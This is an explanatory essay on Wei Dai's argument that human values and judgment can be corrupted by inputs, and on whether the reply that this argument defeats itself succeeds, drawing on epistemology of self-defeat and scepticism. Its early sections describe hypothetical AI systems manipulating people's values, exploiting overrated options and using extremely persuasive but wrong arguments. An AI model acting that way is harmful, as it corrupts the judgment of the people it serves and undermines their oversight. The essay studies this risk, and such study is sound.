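# Does the Argument That Human Values and Reasoning Can Be Corrupted Defeat Itself?

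## The claim that human judgment can be corrupted, and the reply that it refutes itself

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue goals that their designers or users would endorse. Much of this work takes human judgment as the standard. Engineers train a system on what people approve of, have it learn people's preferences from their behavior, or have it ask before it acts. These methods depend on people being right often enough about what they want and what is true. Some writers doubt that they are. They argue that human values and reasoning go wrong on certain inputs, meaning anything that acts on a person's judgment, such as an argument, an experience, a drug, flattery, power, or a message designed to persuade. They conclude that nobody should build powerful AI to follow human judgment without safeguards. This report calls this the corruptibility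 argument.

One reply is that people used human reasoning both to come up with the corruptibility argument and to judge it convincing, so if that reasoning can't be trusted, neither can the argument. This "self-defeat reply" resembles a very old objection to philosophical scepticism, and most of the tools for assessing it come from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief.

Corruption here means a change in someone's values or beliefs, caused by an input, that makes them worse by some stated standard. What standard could count a value as worse is a separate problem. The claim that judgment can be corrupted is narrower than the complaint that some people's values are bad to begin with. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it far from obvious that AI should be aligned with human preferences at all, and they point to sociopaths and sadists. The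 corruptibility argument would still apply in a world without such people, because it concerns what could happen to the judgment of decent people.

### Dai's argument

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography and decision theory, set out the argument in two short forum posts in December 2018. He started from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn a task from examples. One is the adversarial example, an input built to fool the system. Changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier that had labelled it correctly label it as something absurd. The other is distributional shift, which occurs when the inputs a system meets in use differ from those it learned from, as when a program trained on daytime pictures of roads has to work at night. Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgments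 to escape these problems. He described a human being as a sort of machine intelligence that nobody designed with much foresight, made up at least partly of modules that resemble machine-learning systems.

He applied the conclusion to AI systems that work as intended. A system that sincerely tries to help could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development falls behind. It could offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do in a milder form. It could also answer a person's moral question with an argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

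Even trying to find out what somebody wants is risky, because the system would in effect be searching for adversarial examples. It looks for the options that the person rates highest, and those will include options the person has overrated. Suppose, for illustration, that one option in a million gets a wildly inflated rating. Someone choosing among ten options will almost never encounter one, but a system that searches a hundred million will find about a hundred and rank them above everything that is actually good.

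Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI, but he worried that AI would make technology advance faster than people's understanding of how to handle it.

He also considered deliberate attacks. If many AI systems serve different owners, each owner has a motive to use them to manipulate other people's values, and Dai thought the attacker has the easier job. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target now accepts the new values or acts on them, and then adjust. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information and honest discussion, and it is unclear how to do that. Cutting off all outside contact would keep the manipulators out, but it would also be very bad for the person's own moral development. People who are unsure of their values are the most vulnerable, because they still hope to learn and so can't have an AI block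 every message that might change their minds, as someone who feels certain could.

### From rare bugs to a small region of sense

In the discussion under one of the posts, Dai wrote that the comparison with machine learning had changed his view. He had thought that people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behavior in rare edge cases. He came to think that "humans probably only behave sensibly in a small, hard to define region" of the space of inputs, with a lot of bad behavior all around it.

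The change affects how far people should trust their judgment in a new environment. A calculator that gets a few sums wrong is still a good calculator, because its owner can list those sums and avoid them. If human judgment is like that, a new environment is mostly safe unless somebody goes looking for the bugs. But if judgment is more like a street map of one town, it is useless outside the town, and the traveller may not know where the edge is. Novelty alone is then enough to cause failure. Dai concluded that people deserve much more distrust than the talk of bugs would suggest, and that the problem is harder to solve or avoid.

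He gave an example of what leaving the region might involve. A game running on a very powerful future computer accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May the player shut the game down? Does it help to save the state first, and does that still help if the player never means to resume? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game, some of which will run forever? Our gut feelings formed in a world without such cases, so they offer little guidance. Leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

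The example is good evidence that people's intuitions give no answer in some cases, but weaker evidence that people would then behave badly, because someone who notices they have no answer can stop and say so. The claim about the small region rests almost entirely on the similarity between human minds and learned programs. Dai offered no way to measure the region, and described his thinking about it as intuitive and not yet formal.

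### What other researchers said

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose own proposals rely on human overseers, agreed with much of this. He accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, at least by the standards of the idealized selves they would endorse, and that deliberating well is hard, much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he disputed the problem's priority, describing a "mild quantitative disagreement" about how important it is and how much extra work on it would achieve, compared with other problems. He also thought the analogy between human failings and security holes in machine-learning systems added little to the basic claim, since the available remedies for the two look quite different.

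Rohin Shah, who wrote a regular newsletter on alignment research, questioned the analogy. He argued that people should be able to detect when they are facing something like an adversarial example, because they can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know and don't know. He fully expected quick, intuitive value judgments to be badly wrong outside familiar environments, but did not find it obvious that the same holds for conclusions reasoned out step by step. He pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from the ones in which humans evolved, whereas machine-learning models fail on inputs very close to those they trained on.

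Dai conceded that explicit reasoning might eventually converge on correct judgments, given enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he said this might be true only for the few who are especially good at it, and that it can be wrong very often along the way. He also thought it probably has adversarial examples of its own, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

He then described a safety mechanism that people do have. Intuition and explicit reasoning check each other, and a person feels confused when they disagree. The check fails when both go wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, where a wish biases both, or when a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Even when the check works, a person who is confused about their values learns only that something is wrong, not what to do about it. Dai supposed that the mechanism often protects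 people from manipulation by other humans. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where it had failed, and doubted that it would hold against a much stronger persuader.

Shah agreed on balance, though he still thought the case was less clear for explicit reasoning than for intuition. He also mentioned a finding from machine learning that bears on cross-checking. Adversarial examples that fool one model tend to fool models with a different architecture too, so combining several models mostly doesn't help. Nobody knows whether intuition and explicit reasoning differ from each other more than two such models do.

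Participants disagreed about whether instinct should check reflection or the reverse. One held that reflection is the danger and instinct the safeguard, because a grand theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people to bring on a golden age, and people instinctively recoil from that. Dai answered with the example of the game and its accidental creatures, where instinct offers no guidance. He eventually said that each should check the other, which seems right but incomplete.

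So the researchers who argued with Dai mostly accepted that some inputs corrupt human judgment. They argued about how many there are, how urgent they are, and whether people reasoning carefully would notice them. The historical cases support the claim that such inputs exist well enough. Shah's point about the record of explicit reasoning counts against the claim that the region is small, at least for questions of fact. Dai's reply was a conjecture about arguments that might exist.

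The subject still gets little attention. *Human-AI Safety*, a topic page on the Alignment Forum, the main discussion site for this research, is a stub, and the first four posts it lists are Dai's. But the worry is still current. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 Forethought podcast interview with Dai, discusses how worried people should be about AI "superpersuasion". It also discusses whether people need to understand how philosophical reasoning works, a subject Dai calls metaphilosophy, before they can trust AI systems on crucial questions about the long-run future.

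### The self-defeat reply

The reply is that the corruptibility argument is itself a product of human reasoning, and those who accept it have used their own reasoning to judge it sound. If human reasoning cannot be trusted, neither can that judgment, so anyone who accepts the conclusion loses their grounds for accepting it. The critic of human judgment may offer a further argument, for instance that people checked this particular piece of reasoning with unusual care. But human minds produced and judged that argument too, so the same doubt applies to it.

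Statements of this reply are hard to find. No standard text in the alignment literature sets it out, and it was not the objection that Christiano or Shah made, so the version above is a reconstruction. The closest point in the 2018 discussion is a question about values alone. One participant asked how human values could be vulnerable to adversarial examples when those values are the standard for calling an answer wrong. That question is about what "corrupted" means. Answering it would not resolve the self-defeat reply, which concerns the reasoning that leads to the conclusion.

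The reply deserves an answer because Dai's own claims give grounds for it. If some wrong arguments are extremely persuasive, then finding an argument persuasive is weaker evidence for it than people suppose, and this applies to Dai's argument too. And if people respond sensibly only to a small range of inputs, an argument about superhuman persuaders might well fall outside that range, because speculation about future minds is far from the practical problems on which human reasoning built its track record.

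### Corruptible and corrupted

The difference between being corruptible and being corrupted matters a great deal here, and a phrase like "cannot be trusted" easily obscures it. A person is corruptible if some possible input could corrupt them, and corrupted only if such an input has already changed them for the worse. A football referee who would take a bribe is corruptible, but if nobody has ever offered one, the referee has not been corrupted and last season's results are still valid.

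Dai argues primarily that people can be corrupted, which is nearly enough for his practical purpose. A league that learns its referee would take a bribe has good reason to keep gamblers away from the referee, and it can do so without annulling any matches. The only other requirement is some chance that gamblers will come, and Dai's remarks about powerful AI are meant to establish the corresponding risk to human judgment.

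The self-defeat reply has to cast doubt on the particular reasoning that supports the corruptibility argument. The fact that the same people would go wrong on some other input does not obviously do that. How much doubt a mere liability to error should create is a serious question in epistemology, but "human judgment could be corrupted" does not by itself imply "the judgment behind this argument is corrupt."

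Critics of human judgment can also mean claims of very different strength, and the reply does not bear on all of them equally.

The mildest version of the claim, partial corruptibility, is that human judgment fails on some inputs or subjects and works well enough on others. Both of Dai's views, the rare bugs and the small region, are forms of it, since even a small region contains inputs that people judge sensibly. But the smaller the region, the harder it is to be confident that a given argument falls inside it.

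A far stronger claim, which we can call total corruption, is that all human judgment is already corrupted. Anyone who asserts this would have no sound judgment to argue from, so the self-defeat reply seems to apply. Dai claimed much less. He thought explicit reasoning might well reach correct judgments, given time and good people to reason with.

The remaining claim, which I will call hidden corruption, is that corruption occurs and the corrupted person cannot detect it from inside. This could be true even if corruption is rare. A cult recruit may feel more clear-headed than ever, and that feeling is part of what has gone wrong. In a 2022 post, Dai listed some preferences that would have this effect, such as a lack of interest in arguments against one's own moral beliefs, or the liking many powerful people show for advisers who reinforce what they already think. Someone with such preferences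 has lost some of the ability to find the error and may not notice the loss. Hidden corruption is a problem for everyone in the dispute, because neither Dai nor a defender of human judgment can rule it out in their own case just by looking inward.

### Two ways to lose a reason

In epistemology, a defeater is something that takes away a person's justification for a belief, and epistemologists distinguish two kinds. Suppose a traveller believes her train leaves at 9:10 because she read it on a timetable at the station. If a conductor tells her that the train left at 8:50, she has a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the belief false. If she instead notices that the timetable is last year's, she has an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to think the source of the belief is unreliable. The train may still leave at 9:10, but she has lost her reason for thinking so.

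The corruptibility argument works by undercutting, which means that it casts doubt on how a person reached a belief and need not show that the belief is false. For example, it could be used against a moral conviction that someone reached after a month of conversation with a brilliant machine. The self-defeat reply tries to undercut the corruptibility argument in the same way. It questions only where that argument came from, and offers no evidence that people judge well on strange inputs. Shah's objection was a rebuttal. He offered a record of people reasoning well in unfamiliar conditions, which, if it holds up, is a reason to think that people judge well on a wider range of inputs than Dai feared.

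## What it takes for an argument to defeat itself

Suppose small print on the traveller's timetable warned that nothing printed there is reliable. If she believes the warning, she has no reason to believe it. According to the self-defeat reply, the critic of human judgment is in a similar position. But philosophers call several different faults "self-defeat", and most of them do not apply to the corruptibility argument.

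### Kinds of self-defeat

Some claims, such as "John knows that John knows nothing", cannot be true. If John knew that, he would know something. *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth* explains that the philosopher J. L. Mackie called this absolute self-refutation. Castagnoli's *«Everything Is True», «Everything Is False»* lists theses that ancient philosophers accused of refuting themselves, including "Nothing is true" and "To say the false is impossible". The corruptibility argument doesn't have this fault, because human judgment could easily fail on some inputs, even if nobody ever noticed. If the argument has a flaw, it lies in how its conclusion affects the reasons given for it.

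Eric Schwitzgebel (2020), in *On Self-Defeating Skeptical Arguments*, describes two ways this can happen. In propositional self-defeat, an argument relies on a premise that is inconsistent with its conclusion. Someone might argue, for example, that nothing ever causes anything, on the ground that belief in causes makes people superstitious. In methodological self-defeat, a person reaches a conclusion by some method, and the conclusion implies that nobody should rely on that method. Schwitzgebel's example is "Trust me, you shouldn't trust anyone." He points out that one can usually turn a case like this into the propositional kind by writing the method down as a premise:

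1. If a trustworthy person says something, it is true.
2. I am trustworthy.
3. I say that nobody is trustworthy.
4. So nobody is trustworthy.

Line 4 contradicts line 2, so the speaker has given the listener no good reason to accept line 4. The speaker hasn't shown that anybody is trustworthy either. A listener who has spent years among liars might believe line 4 because of that experience.

The third kind of self-defeat doesn't require a contradiction. Silva (2015), in *Epistemically Self-defeating Arguments and Skepticism about Intuition*, calls an argument epistemically self-defeating when the truth of its conclusion, or belief in it, defeats a person's justification for at least one of the premises. For example, a man might recall a dozen occasions when his memory failed him and conclude that his memory is unreliable. The conclusion may be true, and all dozen lapses may have happened,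 but believing it gives him an undercutting defeater for his list, since he compiled the list from memory. Silva counts only essential premises, meaning those without which the rest would not support the conclusion. If the man's wife kept a diary of the lapses, he can rely on that instead of his list and still hold the conclusion.

The wife illustrates another of Silva's points, that epistemic self-defeat is a relation between an argument and a thinker. She can argue that her husband's memory is unreliable because she isn't using his memory to do it. Silva's own example is an argument that Silva himself is not justified in believing anything, which defeats itself only for Silva. So whether the corruptibility argument defeats itself depends on who accepts it. A critic who thought that only other people were corrupt would escape the charge, though he would have to explain why he was an exception.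 Dai's argument covers human beings in general, including Dai. Even so, two people may accept it for different reasons, one because of the analogy with machine learning and the other because of what they know about cults, and it may defeat itself for one of them but not the other.

In *The Self-Effacement Gambit*, Woods describes much the same fault from the position of someone deciding whether to change their mind. Woods calls an argument self-effacing when a person has enough support for its premises now, but would lose some of that support by revising their beliefs to fit its conclusion. For example, some logicians favor systems without transitivity, the rule that if B follows from A and C follows from B, then C follows from A. Ordinary proofs rely on this rule, so these logicians need to show that mathematicians could still prove the usual theorems without it. The available demonstration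 uses transitivity, so anyone who adopts the new logic because of it can no longer use it. Woods thinks that a proof without transitivity must exist, because the result is true, so the convert has lost the reason for believing the result but isn't mistaken about it.

The closest model for the self-defeat reply is the dispute Silva was writing about. Silva uses "intuition" to mean the state in which something simply seems true, without help from the senses, introspection, memory, testimony or inference. Its critics argue that intuition justifies nothing, because a source of evidence justifies beliefs only if it is reliable, and intuition is not. Its defenders, following an idea of Joel Pust's, reply that the critics know by intuition that a source has to be reliable. George Bealer adds that people rely on intuition to decide what counts as an observation, an explanation or a valid deduction.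 Laurence BonJour adds that only intuition gives them a reason to think a conclusion follows from its premises. Silva thinks these replies help intuition less than its defenders hope, but the same kind of reply can be made for human judgment as a whole. People used their judgment to choose the standards by which the corruptibility argument counts a belief as bad, to sort its examples into honest persuasion and manipulation, and to decide that the examples support the conclusion.

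### The reply in numbered steps

Set out in full, the self-defeat reply runs as follows:

1. Some inputs corrupt human judgment. (This is the critic's claim, which the defender grants to see where it leads.)
2. Everyone who accepts the corruptibility argument relies entirely on human judgment in accepting it.
3. If some inputs corrupt human judgment, then the judgment behind the corruptibility argument is either corrupted or impossible to tell from corrupted judgment.
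4. Nobody is justified in accepting an argument by relying on judgment that is corrupted or impossible to tell from corrupted judgment.
5. So nobody is justified in accepting the corruptibility argument.

The short reply, "you say human reasoning can't be trusted, but you used it", leaves out line 3, and without that line its conclusion doesn't follow. Some human reasoning is corrupted, and the argument uses human reasoning, but that doesn't show that this particular reasoning is corrupted, or that there is no way to find out whether it is. A defender of human judgment needs some reason to connect the inputs that corrupt people with the reasoning that led Dai and his readers to their conclusion. Whether there is such a reason depends on how strong the critic's claim is.

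### Does the missing premise hold?

An argument that all human judgment is already corrupted defeats itself, because the judgment behind it would be corrupted too. For this to follow, the corruption has to affect every use of judgment. A whole nation might overrate its own cooking and still count correctly. But someone who holds that no human judgment is sound enough to rely on has no premises left. Silva gives the extreme case, an argument that we cannot have justification to believe anything, and says that any such argument must defeat itself. The self-defeat objection succeeds against the claim that corruption is total, but Dai did not hold that view.

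Line 3 is weakest against the claim that people are only partly corruptible. If failures are rare bugs, there is little reason to suspect a particular argument unless someone can say what is suspicious about it. If people judge sensibly only in a small region, the case for line 3 is stronger, since Dai's argument may lie outside that region. But some parts of his argument are closer to everyday life than others. Everyone knows that people join cults and fall for frauds. The mislabelled photographs are experimental results. The comparison between a brain and an image classifier is more speculative, and forecasts about what powerful AI will do to people are more speculative still.

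Silva's restriction to essential premises matters here because the critic's two claims need different premises. The cults and frauds are enough to show that some inputs corrupt judgment, so a critic can make that claim about bugs without the comparison or the forecasts. To show that the sensible region is small, the critic also needs the more speculative parts of the argument, which are the most likely to lie outside that region. The small-region claim therefore comes much closer to defeating itself than the claim about bugs does.

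The critic might try to exempt the reasoning that the argument needs. Silva considers a similar move in the dispute about intuition, where a critic might say that intuition is reliable in mathematics and logic but not in ethics or metaphysics. He warns that this may not work, because the restricted argument still needs some general principle about when a source justifies beliefs, and intuitions about such principles may be open to the same complaint as moral intuitions, for instance that certain groups disagree about them. So the critic has to check how far the grounds for doubt extend. Dai's main ground is unfamiliarity. That does not obviously threaten the principle that one shouldn't rely on an unreliable source, since people apply this principle all the time to watches, witnesses and weather forecasts. But unfamiliarity might threaten a principle about how to weigh the opinions of superhuman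 minds.

Whether the argument defeats itself also depends on what the critic wants people to do. Under Woods's definition, the test is whether people who follow an argument's advice would lose their support for its premises. Dai advises having safeguards before giving human judgment control over very powerful systems. A person can take that advice and still believe everything that led to it. Similarly, an engineer can conclude from her own calculations that every calculation needs a second check without rejecting the ones she has done.

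Hidden corruption is harder for the critic, because it supports the other half of line 3. The judgment behind the argument may be sound, but if corruption feels like clear thinking, it is unclear how anyone could tell. G. E. Moore, the English philosopher, made the same kind of complaint about dream scepticism, the view that for all you know you are dreaming now. The sceptic starts from the premise that waking experiences resemble the images in dreams. Moore objected, in a passage Schwitzgebel quotes, that anyone who uses this premise implies that he knows dreams have occurred, and a man who might be dreaming may only have dreamed that they did. Schwitzgebel thinks the sceptic doesn't need to claim to know the premise. But a critic of human judgment who does claim to know that hidden corruption happens has to answer Moore.

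One answer is that a sound person may be able to tell that they are sound, even if a corrupted person can't detect their own corruption. A very drunk man may be certain that he is fit to drive, but that gives a sober woman no reason to wonder whether she is drunk. She can't use her certainty as evidence, since he is certain too, but she can point out that she has been drinking water all evening. The critic needs a similar fact about where the argument came from or how it has held up against people who had reason to attack it. Line 3 holds against a critic who has only a strong sense of being right.

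Even then the defender needs line 4, and its second half is very demanding. A shopkeeper who can't tell a good forgery from a real banknote is still justified in taking a note from a customer if forgeries are rare. Hidden corruption can be rare or common, so the difficulty of spotting it doesn't by itself determine how much doubt it should cause.

### A belief that no argument can make false

The critic can keep the belief that some arguments lead people to false conclusions, even if the reasoning behind it was terrible. Suppose an argument convinces someone of this belief, and the belief is false. Then an argument has led that person to a false conclusion, which makes the belief true after all. So anyone who is convinced of this belief by an argument must be right.

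The quality of the argument makes no difference. A swindler who talked people into this belief for his own purposes would not have given them a false one. Undercutting therefore does little damage here. Even if the defender completely discredits the original argument, anyone who has followed the short derivation above still has a reason to think the belief isn't false. They do need to trust themselves to follow a few steps of logic, however, which someone who believed in total corruption could not do.

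The result also creates some difficulty for the defender. A defender who says that the corruptibility argument has misled people into a false conclusion has given an example of an argument misleading people. To avoid this, the defender has to use only an undercutting objection, saying that the conclusion is unsupported without saying that it is false.

The words "on the strength of an argument" are necessary. If somebody believed the same thing on a hunch, and it were false, the hunch would have misled them, but it could still be true that no argument had misled anyone. Nobody can be mistaken in believing the broader claim that some beliefs are false, however they came to believe it, because the mistaken belief would itself be a false one.

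The American philosopher Josiah Royce emphasized a closely related point in *The Religious Aspect of Philosophy* (1885). He had once thought that everything beyond the present moment was open to doubt, and then asked what made that doubt possible. To doubt a statement is to allow that it may be false, so even the most thorough doubter assumes that there can be errors. An opponent might reply that the belief in error is itself an error. Royce called this jargon and compared it to a Cretan's declaration that all statements by Cretans are lies.

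Royce also considered the claim that no judgment is true of anything other than what is in the thinker's mind at that moment. If that claim is true in the ordinary way, it is a counterexample to itself. If it is false, there is real falsehood. If it is neither, nobody has asserted anything. He concluded that to say there is no error is "a flat self-contradiction". The ancient charge against "To say the false is impossible" concerned a similar thesis.

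Royce argued that error is possible only if an infinite mind contains every thought along with the thing the thought is about, and can compare them. Mander, in *Royce's Argument for the Absolute*, reports that contemporaries such as William James received the argument well, and that it is now largely forgotten. The critic of human judgment needs only Royce's premise that there are errors, not his conclusion that an infinite mind exists.

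The preface paradox is another related case. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagined an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that this one contains some, and says so in the preface. He knows that his beliefs cannot all be true, yet each of them seems rational. Makinson tentatively suggested that each belief is rational although the whole collection is not. If he is right about the individual beliefs, this counts against line 4, because a person can admit to errors they cannot identify and still be justified in each separate belief.

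But the preface claim, unlike the claim about arguments, can simply be false. It covers only the statements in the body of the book, and the author may have made no mistakes there. To rule this out, he would have to write "at least one statement in this book, including this one, is false". If that sentence were false, the book would contain a false statement, which would make the sentence true. Philosophers have since discussed beliefs that include themselves in what they cover in this way.

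But if every other statement in the book is true, the new sentence is true only if it is false, and false only if it is true. In *What Can We Learn from the Paradoxes?*, Mackie discussed a similar puzzle that the logician Arthur Prior had studied. Epimenides, a Cretan, says that nothing any Cretan says is true. His remark can't be true, so it seems that it must be false, and in that case some other statement by a Cretan, perhaps by Epimenides himself, must be true. Mackie answered that making one remark doesn't guarantee that a Cretan makes another. If no Cretan ever said anything else, nothing would settle whether the remark was true. The formal proof that there must be another statement works only because it assumes that the remark must be either true or false.

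The same thing could happen to the claim that some arguments lead people to false conclusions. Imagine a community that has only ever come across one argument, and that argument convinces everyone of this claim. They have made no other mistake that could make the claim true. On Mackie's account, these people have been argued into neither a falsehood nor a truth. Real communities have made many other mistakes. Whenever two people argue their way to contradictory conclusions, at least one of them has reached a false one. That is the better reason to think the claim is true, and it doesn't depend on self-reference.

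### How little follows from it

The critic can make the claim somewhat more specific without losing the result. If careful people come to believe, because of an argument, that some arguments mislead even careful people, they can't be wrong about that. The same goes for "some philosophical arguments mislead people", provided a philosophical argument convinced them. The argument for the claim has to belong to the class the claim is about, because it is the one case the derivation depends on.

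When an argument convinces people of something false, it provides only one example of an argument misleading people. Suppose an argument convinces people of the false claim that most arguments mislead. At least one argument has then misled them, but the rest may be fine. Or suppose a sober lecture convinces people of the false claim that flattery leads to false conclusions. The lecture has misled them, but flattery still doesn't lead to false conclusions. Nor does such an example support the advice to build safeguards. If that advice is bad and an argument persuades people to take it, this is another example of a misleading argument, but the advice is still bad.

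When an argument moves someone from a true belief to a false one, they have changed for the worse by the standard of accuracy, so the change counts as corruption in a thin sense. But this single error falls well short of what the critic fears, because one false conclusion need not damage a person's ability to judge the next argument.

The point doesn't carry over to values. Suppose an argument falsely convinces a woman that some inputs make people's values worse. She now has a false belief about values, but she may still care about the same things just as much. In that case her values are no worse, and the claim remains false without contradiction. The false belief might later do harm, for example by making her distrust her own generous impulses, but that depends on her psychology and can't be settled by logic. To show that inputs corrupt values, a critic needs actual cases and a standard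 for judging that the change in each was for the worse.

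## What is left when a sceptical argument defeats itself

If a man argues that his memory is bad by listing his lapses from memory, his argument is bad, but nobody would conclude that his memory must be good. Similarly, if a critic's argument that all human judgment is corrupt defeats itself, the critic has no case, but it doesn't obviously follow that anyone has a reason to trust human judgment.

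### The defense of intuition

Bealer, BonJour and Pust's defense of intuition is the best-developed attempt to restore trust in what a sceptical argument challenges by showing that the argument defeats itself. Silva describes their method as a reductio ad absurdum, which means granting an opponent's premises and showing that something unacceptable follows.

Pust, Bealer and BonJour all argue that critics of intuition depend on it themselves. Pust criticises a principle that allows a person to believe only facts about which judgments she makes and whatever belongs to the best explanation of why she makes them. He replies that people seem to need intuition to justify this principle. Bealer concludes that if a theory that rejects intuition were true, nobody would be justified in believing it. Silva notes that BonJour's point about seeing that a conclusion follows is open to dispute, because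 some epistemologists think a person only needs to reason well, even if she can't say why the reasoning works.

Michael Huemer extends the defense to everything that seems true to a person, including what they see and remember. He argues that people who deny that such appearances are evidence base their denial on how things appear to them, so their view can't be both true and justified.

A defender of human judgment can similarly argue that no case against it can succeed, so people may as well keep trusting it.

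### Why trust does not return

Silva lets the defenders of intuition have their charge of self-defeat and then works out how much they have won. The argument they are attacking runs:

1. Intuition is not reliable.
2. A source of evidence justifies beliefs only if it is reliable.
3. So intuition does not justify beliefs.

According to the defenders, people know line 2 by intuition, so anyone who was justified in accepting line 3 would lose their justification for line 2. Therefore, if people are justified in accepting lines 1 and 2, nobody is justified in accepting line 3.

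However, the defenders also want to say that people are justified in believing the opposite of line 3, that intuition does justify beliefs. Silva argues that the defenders are like a juror who has no good reason to think that a witness is lying and also no good reason to think that she is telling the truth. Lines 1 and 2 plainly imply that intuition does not justify beliefs, so someone who has good grounds for both lines, and has seen what follows from them, can hardly be justified in believing the opposite.

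The defenders could answer that the grounds for line 2 disappear once somebody draws the conclusion, leaving nothing to count against intuition. But Silva has another argument that doesn't use line 2. Even if an unreliable source can sometimes justify beliefs, it can't do so for someone who has good reason to think it unreliable, because that reason is an undercutting defeater for everything the source supports. He compares this to having good reason to believe that a demon is controlling what you see. That would be reason enough to stop trusting your eyes, even without a general theory of evidence.

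So if the evidence against intuition holds up, nobody is justified in believing either that intuition justifies beliefs or that it doesn't, and the remaining option is to suspend judgment. The defenders will protest that they accepted line 1 only for the sake of argument and think it is false. But then they have to show that it is false, and the charge of self-defeat doesn't help them do that. In Silva's phrase, they have to "get their hands dirty" and deal with the evidence, such as studies in which people's intuitions about thought experiments varied with the order in which they considered them. The critics, for their part, aren't justified in saying that intuition has no authority until they answer Bealer, BonJour and Pust.

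A defender of human judgment also needs evidence. It would help to show that cults and frauds mostly catch people who haven't stopped to think, or that image classifiers fail because of some feature that brains lack. Shah's appeal to the record of explicit reasoning offered this kind of evidence, but pointing out that Dai used his own reasoning does not.

But Silva's result doesn't carry over completely. Much of the evidence against intuition comes from sources other than intuition. Researchers hand out questionnaires and count the answers, which they could apparently do even if intuition were worthless, although Bealer would deny it. No human can gather evidence against human judgment without using it. If all human judgment is corrupt, then so is the judgment that certain people joined a cult and came to believe nonsense. A critic who believes in total corruption therefore lacks the undefeated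 evidence of unreliability that Silva's argument needs. To use the argument, this critic needs a way to rely on premises that he isn't entitled to believe.

### The purgative and the ladder

The ancient sceptics had faced this problem. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician, wrote the fullest surviving account of Pyrrhonism, a form of scepticism whose followers set equally persuasive arguments against each other until they suspended judgment. In *Against the Logicians* he argues that there is no such thing as proof, and then states an opponent's objection. If the sceptic has merely asserted that there is no proof, nobody need believe him, since anyone can assert the opposite, but if he has proved it, there is at least one proof.

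One of Sextus's answers is that this argument may be the only exception to its own conclusion. People call Zeus the father of gods and men without meaning that he fathered himself. A critic who says that all human judgment except his own is corrupt makes a similar exception, and he needs to justify it to everyone else.

Sextus gives a better answer when he says that even if the argument cancels itself, this doesn't establish that there are proofs. He compares it to fire that burns itself out along with the wood, a purgative that leaves the body with what it drives out, and a ladder that a man kicks over after climbing it. Castagnoli distinguishes refuting oneself, which commits a person to the opposite of what he said, from making an argument that cancels itself, which commits him to nothing. The opponent needs the sceptic to end up believing in proof, but Sextus's sceptic ends up with no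 belief either way. Sextus also didn't offer the argument as a proof. He says only that it persuades him for the moment and might not do so later.

Discarding an argument after using it, like a ladder after a climb, suits somebody who wants to suspend judgment, but it is of little use to somebody who wants to keep the conclusion. The climber no longer needs the ladder because the roof supports him, whereas a belief that loses its only support is left with none. So a critic who argues that all human judgment is corrupt, and then discards the argument, can't go on believing that it is. He can only suspend judgment about whether any of it is sound. That doesn't help the defender of human judgment either, because someone who is undecided about whether it is sound isn't relying on it with any confidence.

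### Assuming that reasoning works in order to show that it doesn't

Sceptics can also use the reductio themselves. In *On Self-Defeating Skeptical Arguments*, Schwitzgebel reads the philosopher Paul Feyerabend as doing this. When critics complained that Feyerabend used philosophical reasoning to show that nobody should rely on it, he replied that this was his intention. If philosophical reasoning is reliable, then we can rely on his arguments, which show that it is not. So it is unreliable either way. Schwitzgebel says he has likewise used introspective reports to argue that introspective reports are untrustworthy.

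This is why he thinks a dream sceptic has an answer to Moore. The sceptic can suppose that he knows he isn't dreaming. In that case he also knows various things about dreams. But if those things are true, he doesn't know that he isn't dreaming, which contradicts the supposition. The sceptic never has to claim, on his own behalf, that he knows anything about dreams. Machuca, whose own argument comes up below, quotes W. V. O. Quine's similar point that a sceptic may assume science in order to refute it.

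Schwitzgebel says that the reductio works only if everything in it is solid, apart from whatever depends on the supposition. Otherwise the contradiction might come from some other premise, and the supposition might be true.

A critic of human judgment can use this method by first assuming that careful judgment is reliable on every input. Careful people have judged that some arguments have led other careful people to false conclusions. If their judgment is reliable, this has happened, so careful judgment is not reliable on every input. The reductio works, but it proves only partial corruptibility, the mildest of the critic's claims, because the negation of "reliable on every input" is "unreliable on some". To prove total corruption, the critic would have to assume that human judgment is sound somewhere and derive a contradiction. The critic can't do this with the evidence about cults and frauds,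 since a cult recruit can still drive a car and add up a bill.

Schwitzgebel's condition poses a problem for the claim that people judge sensibly only in a small region, because that claim depends on comparing human minds to learned programs. Shah questioned this comparison, and if a contradiction turned up, he could reasonably blame the comparison.

The method has another limit. A reductio ends by inferring that a supposition is false because it led to a contradiction. A critic who really distrusted all human reasoning would have to distrust that inference too, and would have to settle for suspending judgment, as Sextus did.

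### Evolution and doubts that reach every belief

Arguments from evolution are an example of doubt on this scale, and the best known comes from the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Merricks (2002) outlines it in *Conditional Probability and Defeat*. The argument concerns someone who believes in evolution and in naturalism, roughly the view that there is no God or anything like God. Given both beliefs, the probability that her mental faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate. This gives her a defeater for the belief that they are reliable, and nothing defeats that defeater. She therefore has a defeater for everything else she believes, including naturalism.

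Plantinga's reason is that natural selection favors whatever helps creatures survive, which need not be true belief. If a factory judges its thermometers only by how well they sell, some may be accurate, but a customer who knows this can't assume that hers is, and checking it against another from the same factory won't help. Plantinga allows that selection might favor reliable eyesight and memory, but thinks this would not extend to the faculties people use for science or logic. He doesn't object to evolution itself, and in *Evolution versus Naturalism* he writes that he sees no similar problem in combining it with belief in God.

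A naturalist who doubts her faculties can reply that the doubt defeats itself. She must also doubt the reasoning that led her to it, so she has lost her reason for doubt and can go back to trusting her faculties. Plantinga considers this reply in a passage that Machuca quotes in *Global Evolutionary Arguments*. The naturalist still believes in naturalism and evolution when she goes back, so the same argument leads her to doubt her faculties again, and the cycle repeats. Plantinga says that after a few rounds we may as well give up and join Hume in a game of backgammon.

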